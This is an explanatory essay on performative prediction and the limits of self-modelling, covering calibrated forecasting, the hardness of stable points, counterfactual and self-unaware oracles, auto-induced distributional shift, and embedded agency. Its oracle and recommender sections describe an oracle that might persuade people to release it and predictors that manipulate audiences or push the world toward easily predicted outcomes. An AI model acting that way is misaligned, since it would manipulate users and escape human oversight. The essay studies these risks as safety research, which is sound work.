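The 1954 proofs showed that a correct forecast exists but gave no efficient method for finding it. Perdomo's 2025 paper gives an efficient method for a large class of problems. His forecaster sees a person's features x, such as age and smoking history, and publishes a number p. The outcome y, such as heart disease, may depend on x and p in any way, including with jumps.

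His standard of correctness is calibration. Forecasts are calibrated if, among all the cases with a forecast of 30 percent, the event happens in 30 percent. A stricter version requires this to hold within subgroups too, for example among smokers over sixty. Perdomo expresses the requirement as a list of tests. Each test is a function c that gives a weight to every combination of features and forecast, and the forecaster passes if

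| average of c(x, p) × (y − p) | ≤ ε

Whether a forecasting service passes can depend on which tests are used. For the drivers who all react at 50 percent, a service that published 0 and 1 on alternate Saturdays would be wrong every time. It would still pass the test that weights all cases equally, because its average forecast and the average outcome would both be one half. It would fail a test that gives more weight to high forecasts.

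Several known algorithms pass long lists of tests. The one that Perdomo uses as his example, K29, comes from work by Vovk and colleagues in 2005. In each new case it does the following:

1. For a candidate forecast p, it adds up all its past errors, outcome minus forecast. It gives more weight to cases in which the person's features and the forecast were similar to the present ones.
2. If the sum at p = 1 is zero or positive, it publishes 1. If the sum at p = 0 is zero or negative, it publishes 0.
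3. Otherwise it repeatedly halves the interval between 0 and 1 until it finds a p at which the sum is zero, and publishes that.

At such a p, the algorithm's past errors don't indicate that the forecast is too high or too low, so its errors can't build up in one direction, whatever happens next. The proof holds even if an opponent chooses each outcome after seeing the forecast. An audience that reacts to forecasts can do no more damage than such an opponent, so the algorithm doesn't need a model of the reaction. To get a fixed forecasting rule, Perdomo runs the algorithm for n rounds and then, for each new person, picks one of its n successive rules at random.

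By his bound, with 95 percent confidence, the errors on all ten tests are at most 0.12 after feedback on 10,000 forecasts and 0.012 after a million. The algorithm takes only slightly longer to run than similar ones for data that don't react to forecasts.

Perdomo also proved that when the outcome is yes or no, a forecaster that passes suitable tests is performatively stable. Nearly all earlier proofs that an algorithm reaches stability required the reaction to be continuous, which excludes many real institutions. School counsellors, for instance, often give extra help to students whose predicted chances fall below a fixed threshold, so a tiny change in the forecast can change whether a student gets help.

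Calibration doesn't make the forecasts useful, though. In Perdomo's example there are no features, and publishing a forecast p makes the true probability p + 0.01 if p is at most one half, and p − 0.01 if it is higher. A forecaster that picks at random between one half and a number just above it passes every test that varies continuously with p. Its expected squared error is about 0.25, the worst possible in this example, and its forecasts explain none of the variation in outcomes. Always publishing 0, or always publishing 1, would reduce the error to 0.01.

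The example relies on an audience that makes nearly every forecast come true. Contrarian audiences leave much less room for improvement, as in the coast road example. But with either audience, a calibrated forecaster has learned only what follows from the forecasts it publishes. This very partial output-effect model is enough to state the risk accurately, but not to tell whether a different statement would have led to a better or more predictable outcome.

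### Stable points can be very hard to compute

Perdomo's result seems to conflict with *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026), which shows that finding a performatively stable point by any method is PPAD-hard as soon as ρ slightly exceeds 1. A PPAD-hard problem is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, which is a choice of strategies from which no player can gain by deviating alone. Such an equilibrium always exists, but nobody has found an efficient method of computing it, and most experts doubt that there is one.

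The result holds for very simple problems, in which the model is a list x of d numbers, the loss is half the squared distance between x and the outcome, and the outcome is an affine function of x (a linear function plus a constant). The two roads are examples with d = 1. A stable point is a list of forecasts that exactly matches the outcome.

The proof builds a hard problem into the audience's reaction. Anagnostides and colleagues start with a rule F that assigns a correction to every list x. Finding a list that needs no correction is PPAD-hard. They define an audience whose response to the forecasts x is x − λF(x), with a small λ. This audience does almost exactly what is forecast, and only the small discrepancies reveal anything about F. A forecaster who finds a stable point has therefore solved the original problem.

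Reducing λ brings ρ closer to 1, but it also shrinks the discrepancies, so the forecaster has to find the stable point more precisely for the answer to be useful. If the permitted error is ε, the proof needs problems with ρ up to about 1 + 68ε, or about 1.068 for an error of 0.001. The table compares this with what existing methods can do.

| Strength of the reaction | Finding a stable point to within ε |
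|---|---|
| ρ below 1 | Retraining works, but the number of rounds grows like 1/(1 − ρ) |
| ρ up to 1 | A different method is fast, even where retraining goes round in circles |
| ρ above 1 by at most a multiple of ε⁴ | An extension of that method is still fast |
| ρ above 1 by at most a multiple of ε | A slower method takes time polynomial in 1/ε |
| ρ up to about 1 + 68ε | PPAD-hard |

The fast method in the second and third rows uses the ellipsoid algorithm, which encloses the solution in a region and repeatedly cuts away parts that can't contain it. Its running time is polynomial in d and in the number of digits of precision. At ρ = 1, retraining can fail even on easy problems. If a forecast of x leads to an outcome of −x, for example, retraining can alternate between a number and its negative, although 0 is stable. The slower method in the fourth row comes from a 2025 paper by Jelena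 Diakonikolas.

PPAD-hardness would no longer be evidence that the stable point is hard to find if someone found a fast algorithm for Nash equilibria. Anagnostides and colleagues also prove a lower bound that would hold even then. Suppose an algorithm can learn about the audience only by trying out a model and seeing what model retraining would produce. Then the number of trials it needs grows exponentially with d, even if it only has to approximate the stable point and ρ is only slightly above 1.

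Neither result shows that forecasting a single number is hard. The exponential bound rests on a theorem for three or more dimensions, and the hardness proof for two dimensions requires exponentially small errors. In one dimension, if the reaction is continuous, a forecaster can find a correct forecast by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. On the road where drivers react strongly, a forecast of 0.6 turns out too high and a forecast of 0.3 too low, so the correct forecast lies between them. Twenty such steps locate it to within a millionth, however steep the reaction, if the service can measure each response exactly.

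The hard cases are those where a forecaster has to publish many numbers that affect one another. An agency that rates a hundred banks could face this problem if depositors read all the ratings and move their money between banks in response. Whether it does depends on how the depositors react, because the theorems show that some audiences are hard to forecast for, but audiences that react in simpler ways may not be.

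Finding an optimal model can be hard too. In strategic classification, people change their features to get a favourable decision, as when loan applicants open or close credit lines. Hardt and colleagues showed that finding the best classifier is NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm is unlikely to exist. Anagnostides and colleagues later showed that it is hard even to find a classifier that no single change of label would improve.

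### Why both results hold

Perdomo proves that his calibrated forecasters are stable and take little compute to find, while Anagnostides and colleagues prove that stable points are hard to find. Both results hold because Perdomo uses a looser definition of stability. His forecaster may choose at random among many rules, and it must do at least as well as every model on a given list but need not be on that list itself. Anagnostides and colleagues require a single fixed list of numbers that stays the same when the model is retrained on the reactions it causes.

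Allowing random forecasts makes a large difference. If publishing x always leads to the outcome −x, a forecaster that publishes 1 and −1 equally often is right on average, though wrong each time. Anagnostides and colleagues use an efficient algorithm to find a random mixture of points that satisfies a stability condition on average. For reactions with ρ at or barely above 1, they can turn the mixture into a single point that is nearly stable, but this step fails for stronger reactions.

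The hard cases also differ from Perdomo's setting in that each outcome can depend on many of the published numbers at once. In Perdomo's setting, each person's outcome depends only on that person's features and the one number published about them. The forecaster therefore faces a separate one-dimensional problem for each person, however many people there are, which is why K29 can find its forecast by repeatedly halving an interval.

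A result from game theory suggests that calibration in those cases can't always be achieved with little computation. In *Deterministic Calibration and Nash Equilibrium*, Kakade and Foster proved that if all the players of a game choose their actions using a public forecast that is calibrated in a weak sense, the forecasts are frequently close to a Nash equilibrium. If calibrated forecasts for a whole game took as little computation as forecasts of single numbers, it seems that anyone could find equilibria quickly by simulating the players.

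Finding a list of forecasts that comes true can be PPAD-hard even when the forecaster has a complete description of how the audience will react. In the hard cases, the audience's behaviour is an affine function that is easy to write down. A system with a perfect human model could predict the response to any list it considered and still be unable to find the one that comes true. This limits what a full model can achieve, but it gives narrow systems no advantage, because a narrow system that had to publish the same hundred ratings would have to solve the same problem.

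If the forecasts are separate and the system gets enough feedback, it doesn't need a model of the reaction. A hospital that makes thousands of forecasts a year can get that feedback, but the agency rating the bank can't, because each bad forecast it tries may make a bank fail. To be right the first time, the agency has to know in advance how depositors will react, at least to numbers near the one it plans to publish. That is harder if the depositors are also trying to predict the agency.

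## Can a system do useful work while leaving itself and its audience out of its model?

The agency that rates the bank could avoid predicting its readers' reactions by forecasting how likely the bank would be to fail if nobody read the forecast. That probability exists no matter how depositors react to ratings. Several proposed AI systems similarly leave out the effects of their answers, the system itself, or people in general. These proposals test whether a general system has to model people and its own outputs merely because the world contains them.

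### An oracle scored only when nobody reads it

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, assume the worst about an oracle: it is arbitrarily intelligent, and at least one of its possible answers would lead people to release it from confinement. If its reward depends on what happens after people read the answer, it may do best by giving that one. Their "counterfactual oracle" works as follows:

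1. Someone asks for a quantity F that a machine can check later, such as a company's profit.
2. The oracle produces an answer o.
3. With a small probability, a device hides the answer from everyone. This is an erasure, E.
4. After an erasure, an automatic system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy. Otherwise the oracle gets zero and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer.

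The reward is I(E) × S(F, o), where I(E) is 1 if the answer is erased and 0 otherwise. S is a proper scoring rule, meaning its average is highest when o is the expected value of F. One example is the negative squared error, −(F − o)². Since the answer affects the reward only if it is erased, the oracle's best answer is the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer.

Let F be 1 if the bank fails and 0 if it survives. As before, the bank fails with probability 0.1 + 0.8p when the agency publishes p. Suppose it fails with probability 0.2 when the agency publishes nothing.

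| Answer | Expected squared error if people read it | Expected squared error if nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.196 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

An oracle scored on published forecasts does best with 0 or 1, like the agency, while one scored on erased forecasts does best with 0.2 and worst with 1. If erasures happen once in a hundred questions, the average reward is a hundred times smaller, but the ranking of answers is the same.

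But when the agency publishes 0.2, the true risk rises to 0.26. Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated this kind of error by training a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. After a published forecast, a company earned 70 percent of what it would otherwise have earned plus 60 percent of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 if the network published a forecast of 6. The network's error on erased forecasts fell to zero, but its error on published ones did not. A forecast of 10.5 would have come true for that company, but training did not reward the network for finding it.

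So this oracle can't tell its users what will happen once they have read its answer. For warnings, they may want a prediction that leaves out their reaction. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks hope for predictions that prevent themselves from coming true. In the summer of 2014, one forecast put the number of Ebola cases at up to 1.4 million by early 2015 if nobody intervened further. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World (Predict-O-Matic Problems)* recounts that this forecast proved far too high, but helped prompt the international response that averted the worst.

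In other cases, acting on the answer does harm. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) cites a medical model that rated patients with asthma at lower risk from pneumonia. Their risk was lower because doctors already treated them more aggressively. A counterfactual oracle would give the same low figure, since doctors who don't see its forecast would keep treating these patients aggressively. If a hospital relaxed the treatment because of that figure, the risk would go up.

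The hospital should ask what would happen under lighter treatment. But the oracle has an incentive to answer that question well only if doctors give the lighter treatment when an erasure occurs. Armstrong and O'Rourke make this point about any question of the form "will this medical treatment work". The staff must also not ask a second oracle after an erasure. If the first oracle can predict that they will, its best answer describes a world in which people read the second one's forecast. The oracle also learns only from erasures, so if one question in a hundred leads to an erasure, it needs a million questions to get 10,000 training examples.

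*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which answers are erased only in the imagined world that the system uses for planning. Nobody has to throw away real answers, though accuracy presumably depends on how well the system can predict a situation that never occurs.

Either version lets the oracle omit only an output-effect model for the answers people read. It still needs a human model, and possibly a very good one, because it has to predict what depositors will do without a rating to go by in order to arrive at 0.2 for the bank.

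Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design lets people read every answer but restricts the oracle to a short list, in the extreme case "yes" and "no", which leaves it little room to persuade anyone to release it. They recommend this design for questions whose best answer is the same whether or not the oracle speaks. The question about the bank isn't one of these, because even a one-word answer can start a bank run. If depositors treat "it will fail" as a forecast of 1, the bank fails nine times out of ten, although it would probably have survived if the oracle had said nothing.

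### An oracle that does not know it exists

In *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, Steven Byrnes (2019) proposed removing the system from its own world model. The program would learn to fill in hidden parts of a huge body of data, such as everything on the internet, and so acquire a detailed model of the world in which nothing is labeled "me". If the program runs on a supercomputer in Mexico, it may learn from the news that such a project exists there, but it doesn't connect the project with itself.

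Such a program can't take a request in the usual way, because it has no concept of a request. Instead, ordinary interface code searches the program's model. To find a cure for cancer, the code looks for the least improbable scenario in which somebody discovers one within ten years. In that scenario, a university scientist might combine immune therapy X with blood therapy Y. People read this and combine X and Y themselves.

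The method becomes less straightforward once the cure is in the news. If someone then asks the program about Alzheimer's disease, it may find that the most likely route to a cure is for the scientists in Mexico to consult their oracle. That oracle is the program itself, so predicting it perfectly would require the program to simulate itself endlessly. Byrnes suggests avoiding this by asking for a scenario in which a group with no access to any AI oracle finds the cure.

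He claimed that systems of this kind would be competitive with any other type of AI, despite the apparent disadvantages that they can't use reinforcement learning and need a person to carry out their suggestions. He doubted that reinforcement learning was necessary, since a system could learn so much from prediction alone, with 100,000 years of video on YouTube by his account. To address the need for a person, he thought the oracle could help design a safe agent, or improve its own design if someone described it in the third person.

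Asking the oracle how people might have cured Alzheimer's without AI limits it to guessing what they might plausibly have discovered by themselves. Byrnes relies on this limit for safety, and advises users to check that the scenario's probability is not outlandishly small. A cure that people would almost certainly miss would fail this check, but that is the kind of cure for which they most need the oracle. The oracle can also leave important details out of a scenario. Byrnes imagines one in which the "cure" is a plague that wipes out humanity, and the oracle omits this detail as irrelevant. He would deal with this by asking follow-up questions about each therapy's effects.

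Commenters disputed that anyone could build such a system. One argued that a program trained to predict the world will tend to learn that it affects the world, because knowing this often improves its predictions. The Mexican oracle can learn from news reports alone that the oracle's answers change medical research, but it can't allow for the answer it is about to give. Its forecasts will therefore be worst where that answer matters most.

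The same commenter thought that nobody could tell in advance whether a trained system would be self-unaware. Byrnes's clearest example of a self-unaware system had been a computer with unlimited power running Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that searches all possible prediction programs and favours short ones that fit the data. When challenged, he conceded that he had got this wrong. The search procedure has no concept of itself, but the program it selects might have one, and whether it would was no longer obvious to him. The same problem applies to neural networks because, as he remarked, researchers understand the procedure that trains a language model far better than they understand the model it produces.

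Another commenter argued that the danger comes from how a system chooses its outputs. On this view, a system becomes an agent when it tries out different outputs in its world model and picks one for its predicted consequences, whereas a sentence in memory such as "I am running on this computer" does nothing by itself. The safety of Byrnes's design then comes from leaving out that choice, and leaving out the "me" is only one way to do so. This makes the proposal similar to Karnofsky's tool, and Byrnes agreed that they belong to the same genre.

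His own view soon changed, and in August 2019 he replaced the earlier post with *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety*. The new post still argued that systems trained by prediction could become safe, unambitious oracles, but only under certain constraints. Later that month, in *Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions*, he described how such a system might begin to give manipulative answers if it interacts with people and builds those interactions into its world model. In 2021, he wrote in *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* that the original "wasn't a great post".

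Later work kept the method of asking for conditional predictions. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) treats large language models as predictive models of the world and examines how to get useful outputs by choosing the conditions carefully. It regards cases where the model ends up predicting another AI system's output as a potentially fatal problem. As AI systems write more text, it becomes harder to describe a believable future that doesn't include them.

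### Systems with no model of people

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant (2019) call for more research on AI systems that do not model people. They imagine a system that designs a mass transit network for a new city. Its builders first test it on invented city data, and the plans look good. If the system knows nothing about people, this is fairly strong evidence that the plans are good, because the system could not have aimed to make them look good. If it models what people approve of, it may have found a plan that pleases the inspectors more than it helps the passengers. They compare this to a student who studies past exam papers, which makes a high mark weaker evidence that the student knows the subject.

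Programming errors are another concern. If someone accidentally reverses the sign of a system's objective, the result is probably less terrible when the objective concerns puzzles than when it concerns what people want. A good psychological model would also help a faulty system deceive its operators. And a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person might itself be able to suffer.

Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge several difficulties with avoiding human models. People's wishes are the natural source of information about which behaviour is useful. Without a human model, somebody has to specify each task completely, and explicit objectives usually omit something people care about. Tasks also carry information about people, since a transit network is for passengers and even a puzzle reveals something about whoever set it. Imitating human thought may also be the best way to perform well at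 some tasks.

A system without a human model also can't foresee how society will respond to its plans. The transit designer could minimise travel times for a fixed list of journeys, but it could not predict who would move house to be near a new station, or whether residents would block a line through their park. The planners would have to make those predictions themselves, about plans that no person had thought of. How much a system loses depends on how much people's reactions affect the success of its work.

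A system that proves mathematical theorems loses almost nothing by leaving itself and its audience out of its model. People only have to choose the theorem, because a program can check each step of the proof and the theorem's truth doesn't depend on who reads it.

A system searching for a molecule that binds to a given protein loses little by leaving itself and its audience out of its model. The search requires knowledge of chemistry and biology, and patients' habits matter only later, when somebody asks whether they will accept a daily injection. Designers who think of this beforehand can require that the drug work as a tablet, and the system can meet that requirement without representing the reason for it. The system therefore misses only what its designers failed to think of.

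The result of a drug trial depends partly on how people behave. If 400 participants must finish and one in five drops out, the organisers have to enrol 500. The dropout rate is a very partial model of people, and a system can take it from the records of earlier trials. But if participants leave because the drug isn't helping them, the rate is not enough, because the results from those who stay will make the drug look better than it is. To correct for that, the system has to represent why people leave. It can still leave itself out of its model, as long as nobody acts on its forecasts before the trial ends.

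A system that leaves itself and its audience out of its model would be nearly useless in a negotiation. Without a human model, it can work out what each possible agreement is worth to its own side, but not which ones the other side would accept or what they would infer from its opening offer. It also needs an output-effect model, because the purpose of an offer is to produce a reaction. Scoring the system on unread answers would be pointless, because an offer achieves nothing if the other side never reads it.

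A system that works only on proofs and molecules could be extremely valuable, but it would not be general in the sense used here, because many goals in many settings resemble the negotiation.

### Influence without a model

Such a confined system can still affect people. The Black–Scholes formula calculates the price of an option, the right to buy or sell a share at an agreed price, from quantities such as the share's current price and how much it fluctuates. It represents neither the traders who use it nor itself. According to a comment on *Real-Life Examples*, option prices varied widely before the formula appeared and then converged on the prices it gave. The story may be apocryphal, but a formula can have this effect because people who believe it trade at its prices.

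Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, which *Real-Life Examples* summarises, is about a machine whose makers ask only for accurate forecasts. If it predicts that stocks will rise, they rise, and many people vote according to its predictions. A character comes to fear that it will push the world towards whatever is easiest to predict, however grim. The rating agency that gains accuracy by starting a bank run is a small example of this.

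John Maxwell's *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* (2019) argues that keeping the machine ignorant of itself, as Byrnes proposed, isn't a sufficient remedy. Suppose forecaster A predicts the bank's fate by writing a story of the coming year and revising whatever seems implausible, and A believes that another forecaster, B, is always right. A story in which B publishes 0.2 and the risk then becomes 0.26 contradicts that belief, so A changes B's figure to 0.26. That raises the risk to 0.308, and the revisions continue until they settle at 0.5, the self-consistent forecast. A needs no self-model for this, whether B is a rival or is A itself under a description that A doesn't recognise.

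In the comments on the post, Maxwell admitted that he no longer thought this was certain, because each revision removes one implausibility and creates another. But a story without contradictions would still be among the most plausible available, so a thorough search would tend to find it.

Repeated use, like repeated retraining, can have the same effect without any such search. If the agency's program reads each published rating in the news and correctly forecasts the resulting risk, its ratings climb to 0.5 by the same steps. Two programs that have no model of themselves but read each other's forecasts could reach the same result. Maxwell also describes a predictor that simulates a weaker copy of itself, which in turn simulates an even weaker one, and each layer brings the answer a step closer to being self-consistent. He suggests asking for predictions that assume everybody ignores both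 them and the predictions of any other highly accurate forecaster, and then asking what would follow from a particular action.

In all these cases the program at least represents a forecaster or the effect of a forecast, but influence can arise without either. When Byrnes raised the possibility of manipulative predictions, a commenter on *self supervised learning and manipulative predictions* replied that ordinary training would not encourage them. Gradient descent adjusts a network to reduce its present error, and a manipulative answer increases that error, even if it makes later predictions easier. Krueger and colleagues tested almost exactly this claim.

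The simplest learner consists of two numbers, its guesses for two random quantities. Both quantities average zero, so guessing zero for each minimizes the present squared error. But whenever the second guess is above 0.5, the first quantity stops varying at the next step. Raising the second guess from zero to just over 0.5 therefore adds about 0.25 to the present squared error but removes all the unavoidable error in the first quantity one step later.

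Under gradient descent alone, the learner almost never took advantage of this, as the commenter had expected. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20 percent with copies of the best. With large populations, the second guess often ended up above 0.5, because a learner that happened to guess high had an easier task later, scored better and was copied. Two numbers can't contain a model of what they cause, so selection produced this result without any learner representing the effect.

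The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its present reward by half a point and raises its next reward by a full point. The learner is trained to maximize only its present reward, so it should always defect. It did so with the standard method, but population-based training again produced cooperation. Q-learning, a common method that estimates the value of each action, also produced cooperation, without any selection. In three of five runs, the learner cooperated about 80 to 90 percent of the time. It usually repeats its last move, so cooperation mostly follows cooperation and earns 0, while defection mostly follows defection and earns −0.5. Q-learning therefore attributes the effect of the previous move to the present one.

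Krueger and colleagues found a partial remedy, context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner gives up reward now, another learner gets the later benefit. This brought behaviour in both tests close to normal, though with ten learners and selection at every step, cooperation still occurred up to 20 percent of the time.

The third experiment simulates a news service. A small neural network predicts which type of article each user will click and uses that prediction to choose the top article. Seeing a topic at the top always increases a user's interest in it, and users whose interests match the top article become more likely to return. In 20 paired trials, population-based training with 20 learners produced accurate predictions sooner than ordinary training did. It also changed users' interests faster and further, and the mix of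 users faster. After a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of a single type of user. Population-based training caused this extra change only in learners that were right more than 60 percent of the time. Below that level, it caused less change than ordinary training.

The researchers built the users' susceptibility into the simulation, so the experiment doesn't measure how strongly real recommendation systems change their audiences. It does show that the choice of training method can increase how much users change, even when the measure of success stays the same. Context swapping, which had worked in the two simpler tests, failed here.

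The simulated news service's accuracy improved steadily, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the change in its users. The researchers detected that change by comparing each user type's interests, and the mix of users, with what they were at the start. A company that wants to know whether its recommender is changing people has to make the same comparison and also estimate how much they would have changed anyway. To do this, the company needs its own output-effect model, even if the recommender has none.

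## Why can a system inside the world not hold a full model of it?

The counterargument's second premise is that an embedded agent can't fully model the world, because it is smaller than the world that contains it. If so, a company that wants to know how its news recommender changes people can't fully model its users, the recommender and its own decisions. Three difficulties support this premise, though discussions often treat them as one. Two concern resources, since a full model may not fit into the system's memory and may take too long to run. The third is that some of the system's predictions may become false because it made them.

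### A memory smaller than its world

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, compare two characters. Alexei plays a video game. He can hold the entire game in his mind, and he doesn't need to think about himself because he isn't in it. Emmy is part of the world she is trying to change, and smaller than it. To model this world in every detail, she would have to model herself in every detail. That self-model would be as big as all of Emmy, but "an agent can't fit inside its own head" (*Embedded World-Models*, a web chapter of the same work from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute).

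Suppose a program has 8 bits of memory and its world, including the program, has 12 bits. The memory has 2⁸ = 256 possible states and the world has 2¹² = 4,096, so each state of the memory must stand for 16 states of the world on average.

The program could use four of its bits as a copy of the four bits outside it. While the copy is correct, it fully describes the outside. But whatever the memory contains, the outside bits could have any of 16 values, and the copy matches only one of them, so nothing in the memory can guarantee that the copy is up to date. The program in this example also makes up two thirds of its world, which is an unusually large share. If the world had 1,000 bits and the memory still had eight, each state of the memory would be compatible with 2⁹⁹² worlds.

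Breuer (1995), in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, proved that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. This holds in classical and quantum physics, whether or not chance plays a part. The proof depends on the observer being only part of the system, so the whole can differ while the observer's state stays the same. The theorem doesn't otherwise limit how many states an observer can distinguish.

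One objection is that a description can be much shorter than the thing it describes. "A million zeros" is only three words. If the world follows simple laws from a simple beginning, a short program could generate its whole history, including the system that contains the program. MIRI accepts that an agent smaller than the world might know the true laws and starting conditions but be able to work out their consequences only very roughly.

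A program can also contain its own complete source code. The trick works in English too:

Print the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

A program can print its own complete source code even though it contains a quoted copy of only half of that code. Programmers call such a program a quine. Demski and Garrabrant use this technique to let an agent and its universe refer to each other's code. A system that is part of the world can therefore store an exact description of the world's code, or of its own.

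The size argument still applies to momentary states. A program's code can stay the same while its memory changes at every step. The 8-bit program would need all 8 bits to keep a separate record of which of its 256 states it is in, leaving no room for anything else. Adding memory doesn't help, because the new memory has states to record too. The record could be shorter if most states never occurred, but then the program would be wasting most of its memory.

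A system that stores only the code avoids this problem, but it has to run the code to find out what will happen.

### A simulation that contains itself

A program that predicts its own answer by simulating itself step by step gets the prediction no sooner than it would have reached the answer directly. If the answer takes a thousand steps, the simulation takes at least a thousand too.

If the program needs a prediction of its own answer before it can answer, it never finishes. A faithful simulation must also simulate how the program makes that prediction, which requires another simulation, and so on. Let T be the number of steps the program takes to answer. It has to simulate all T steps and then take at least one more, so T ≥ T + 1, which no finite number satisfies. MIRI describes the same infinite loop for two agents that each run the other's program to see what it will do. Maxwell's predictor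 avoided the loop by simulating a weaker copy of itself, which isn't a full model.

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that a predicting machine cannot fully predict its own future. He assumed a physical machine that needs time to work out and record its answers, so it can reach the future state before it has finished describing that state. In *Physical limits of inference* (2007), the physicist David Wolpert considers this argument too informal and calls Popper's notion of "structurally identical predictors" formally meaningless. The comparison of T with T + 1 doesn't depend on that notion.

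A system can sometimes predict a result without simulating every step that leads to it. A program that adds the numbers from 1 to 1,000 one at a time takes about a thousand steps, while the formula n(n + 1)/2 gives the answer, 500,500, in three. This works when a process has a regularity that allows steps to be skipped. For example, a program whose letters to patients always end with the same sentence can predict that sentence without drafting the letter.

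If a system already answers as fast as possible, no shortcut can produce exactly the same answer sooner. If one could, the system could return the shortcut's result and skip the rest of its work. The time hierarchy theorem, a general result of this kind in complexity theory, shows that there are problems a program can solve within a given time that no program can solve in much less.

Even then, parts of the answer may be easy to predict. A program that multiplies 7,318 by 4,263 has to do the whole calculation to get 31,196,634. But the last digit must be 4, because 8 × 3 = 24. The answer must also have eight digits, because it lies between 7,000 × 4,000 = 28 million and 8,000 × 5,000 = 40 million.

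The time argument also does little to limit predictions about others, because a faster computer can simulate a program and finish before the original. A patient may take days to decide whether to keep taking her tablets, and the argument rules out predicting her decision by simulation only if the simulation takes longer than she does.

### An answer that makes itself false

Suppose a program has to announce whether its next output will be 1, and its code then makes it do the opposite of what it announced. If it announces "yes", it outputs 0, and if it announces "no", it outputs 1. The announcement is wrong either way, and more memory or time would not help. MIRI gives the example of someone who has to map the final route of a road under construction, while the builders look at each map and build the road to make it wrong.

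In 1936, Alan Turing used a similar construction to prove that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such a decider existed, someone could write a program that runs the decider on its own code and then does the opposite of what the decider predicts. The proof needs programs with unlimited memory. If a program's memory is finite, a large enough outside computer could run it until it either stopped or returned to an earlier state, which would show that it was in a loop. The program that contradicts its own announcement needs only a few bits of memory, so that contradiction also arises in finite machines.

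Donald MacKay, a physicist who studied the brain, applied a related idea to people in 1960. He assumed that a change in what someone believes is also a change in their brain, so a prediction of a woman's brain state may be right if she never hears it but wrong if she hears and believes it. Wolpert reads MacKay as claiming that no prediction can account for the effect of a person's learning it, and replies that this contradicts well-established results in control engineering. Wolpert is right that the general claim is false, since a forecast of 0.467 on the coast road takes account of how drivers respond to it. MacKay's argument works only in cases like that of the road builders, where any prediction would be wrong once people heard it.

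Wolpert gives the argument a precise form. Let U be the set of all possible histories of the universe. An inference device, such as a computer together with the scientist who uses it, has two parts:

- a setup X(u), which describes how someone has configured the device in history u;
- a conclusion Y(u), which is "yes" in some histories and "no" in others.

The device can infer a quantity Γ if, for every possible value γ, there is a setup such that the device correctly answers "Is Γ equal to γ?" in every history in which it has that setup.

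For every device, there is a yes-or-no question that it can't reliably answer. One is "Will your answer be 'no'?", since both possible answers are wrong. So no device can infer its own conclusion.

The question needn't mention the computer. Suppose the universe follows deterministic and reversible laws, and a computer will display "yes" or "no" at noon today. Collect all the states the universe could be in at noon with "yes" on the display, and work out what each will have become by noon tomorrow. Then ask the computer whether tomorrow's universe will be outside this collection. The true answer is "yes" exactly when the display shows "no", so the computer's answer is always wrong. Wolpert points out that writing the correct answer into the computer's program doesn't help.

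Wolpert also proved that two devices, A and B, can't infer each other if the setup of one never restricts the setup of the other. If they could, someone could set up A so it was certain to give the same answer as B, and B so it was certain to give the opposite answer to A. But their answers can't be both the same and opposite. So even if A can predict everything else, it can't predict B while B predicts A.

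These results require very few assumptions. They don't depend on the laws of physics, and they would apply even to a device more powerful than any ordinary computer. In a later paper, *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017), Wolpert notes that the limits hold even if the universe has only finitely many possible states. An earlier paper, *On the computational capabilities of physical systems part I*, proves that no computer can correctly predict everything about every physical system before it happens. Wolpert describes this as a limit on speed, but slowness can't be the explanation, because the same proof shows that no computer can infallibly reconstruct the past.

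The results also exclude only a device that is right about everything. Wolpert grants that the limits are often irrelevant in practice, since people usually want answers to particular questions. He proved that for any single quantity, a device could exist that infers it.

A system's knowledge of its present state has a similar limit. Aerts (2018), in *Undecidable classical properties of observers*, proves that an observer has some definite yes-or-no property that it can't observe perfectly. An observation is perfect if it is right whatever state the observed thing is in. The proof assumes that an observation leaves its result in the observer's own state, and that the observer can reverse its test so that "yes" becomes "no".

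Aerts's proof is, in outline, a diagonal argument. Each state of the observer is a way of testing something. A state is self-denying if an observer in that state gets the result "no" when it tests itself. A state that tested perfectly for self-denial would have to give "yes" about itself exactly when it gave "no". Aerts's observer fails because of this contradiction, whereas Breuer's can't know its own world completely because it is only a part of that world.

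### When a correct self-prediction does harm

Even a system that predicts itself correctly can have trouble using that prediction to make a choice. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that can take either five dollars or ten and wants as much money as possible. If it is already certain that it will take the five, the probability of taking the ten is zero, and the usual formula for what would happen if it took the ten gives 0/0, which is undefined.

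An agent that reasons by logical proof can make a worse mistake. Suppose it searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the five I get x, and if I take the ten I get y". It takes the five if it finds a proof in which x is larger than y, and otherwise takes the ten. A proof of "if I take the five I get five, and if I take the ten I get nothing" would therefore make it take the five. The statement would then be true, because the agent would not have taken the ten, and in logic an "if" sentence is true whenever its condition is false.

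According to Löb's theorem, if it is provable that a proof of a statement would make the statement true, then the statement is provable. So if the agent searches for long enough, it will find the proof and take the five.

This difficulty arises when an agent treats its own choice as a fact to predict. An agent whose model takes each action as given, as in the theorem of Richens and colleagues, can compare the two amounts without predicting which one it will take. In this case, the agent makes a better decision by leaving part of itself out of its model.

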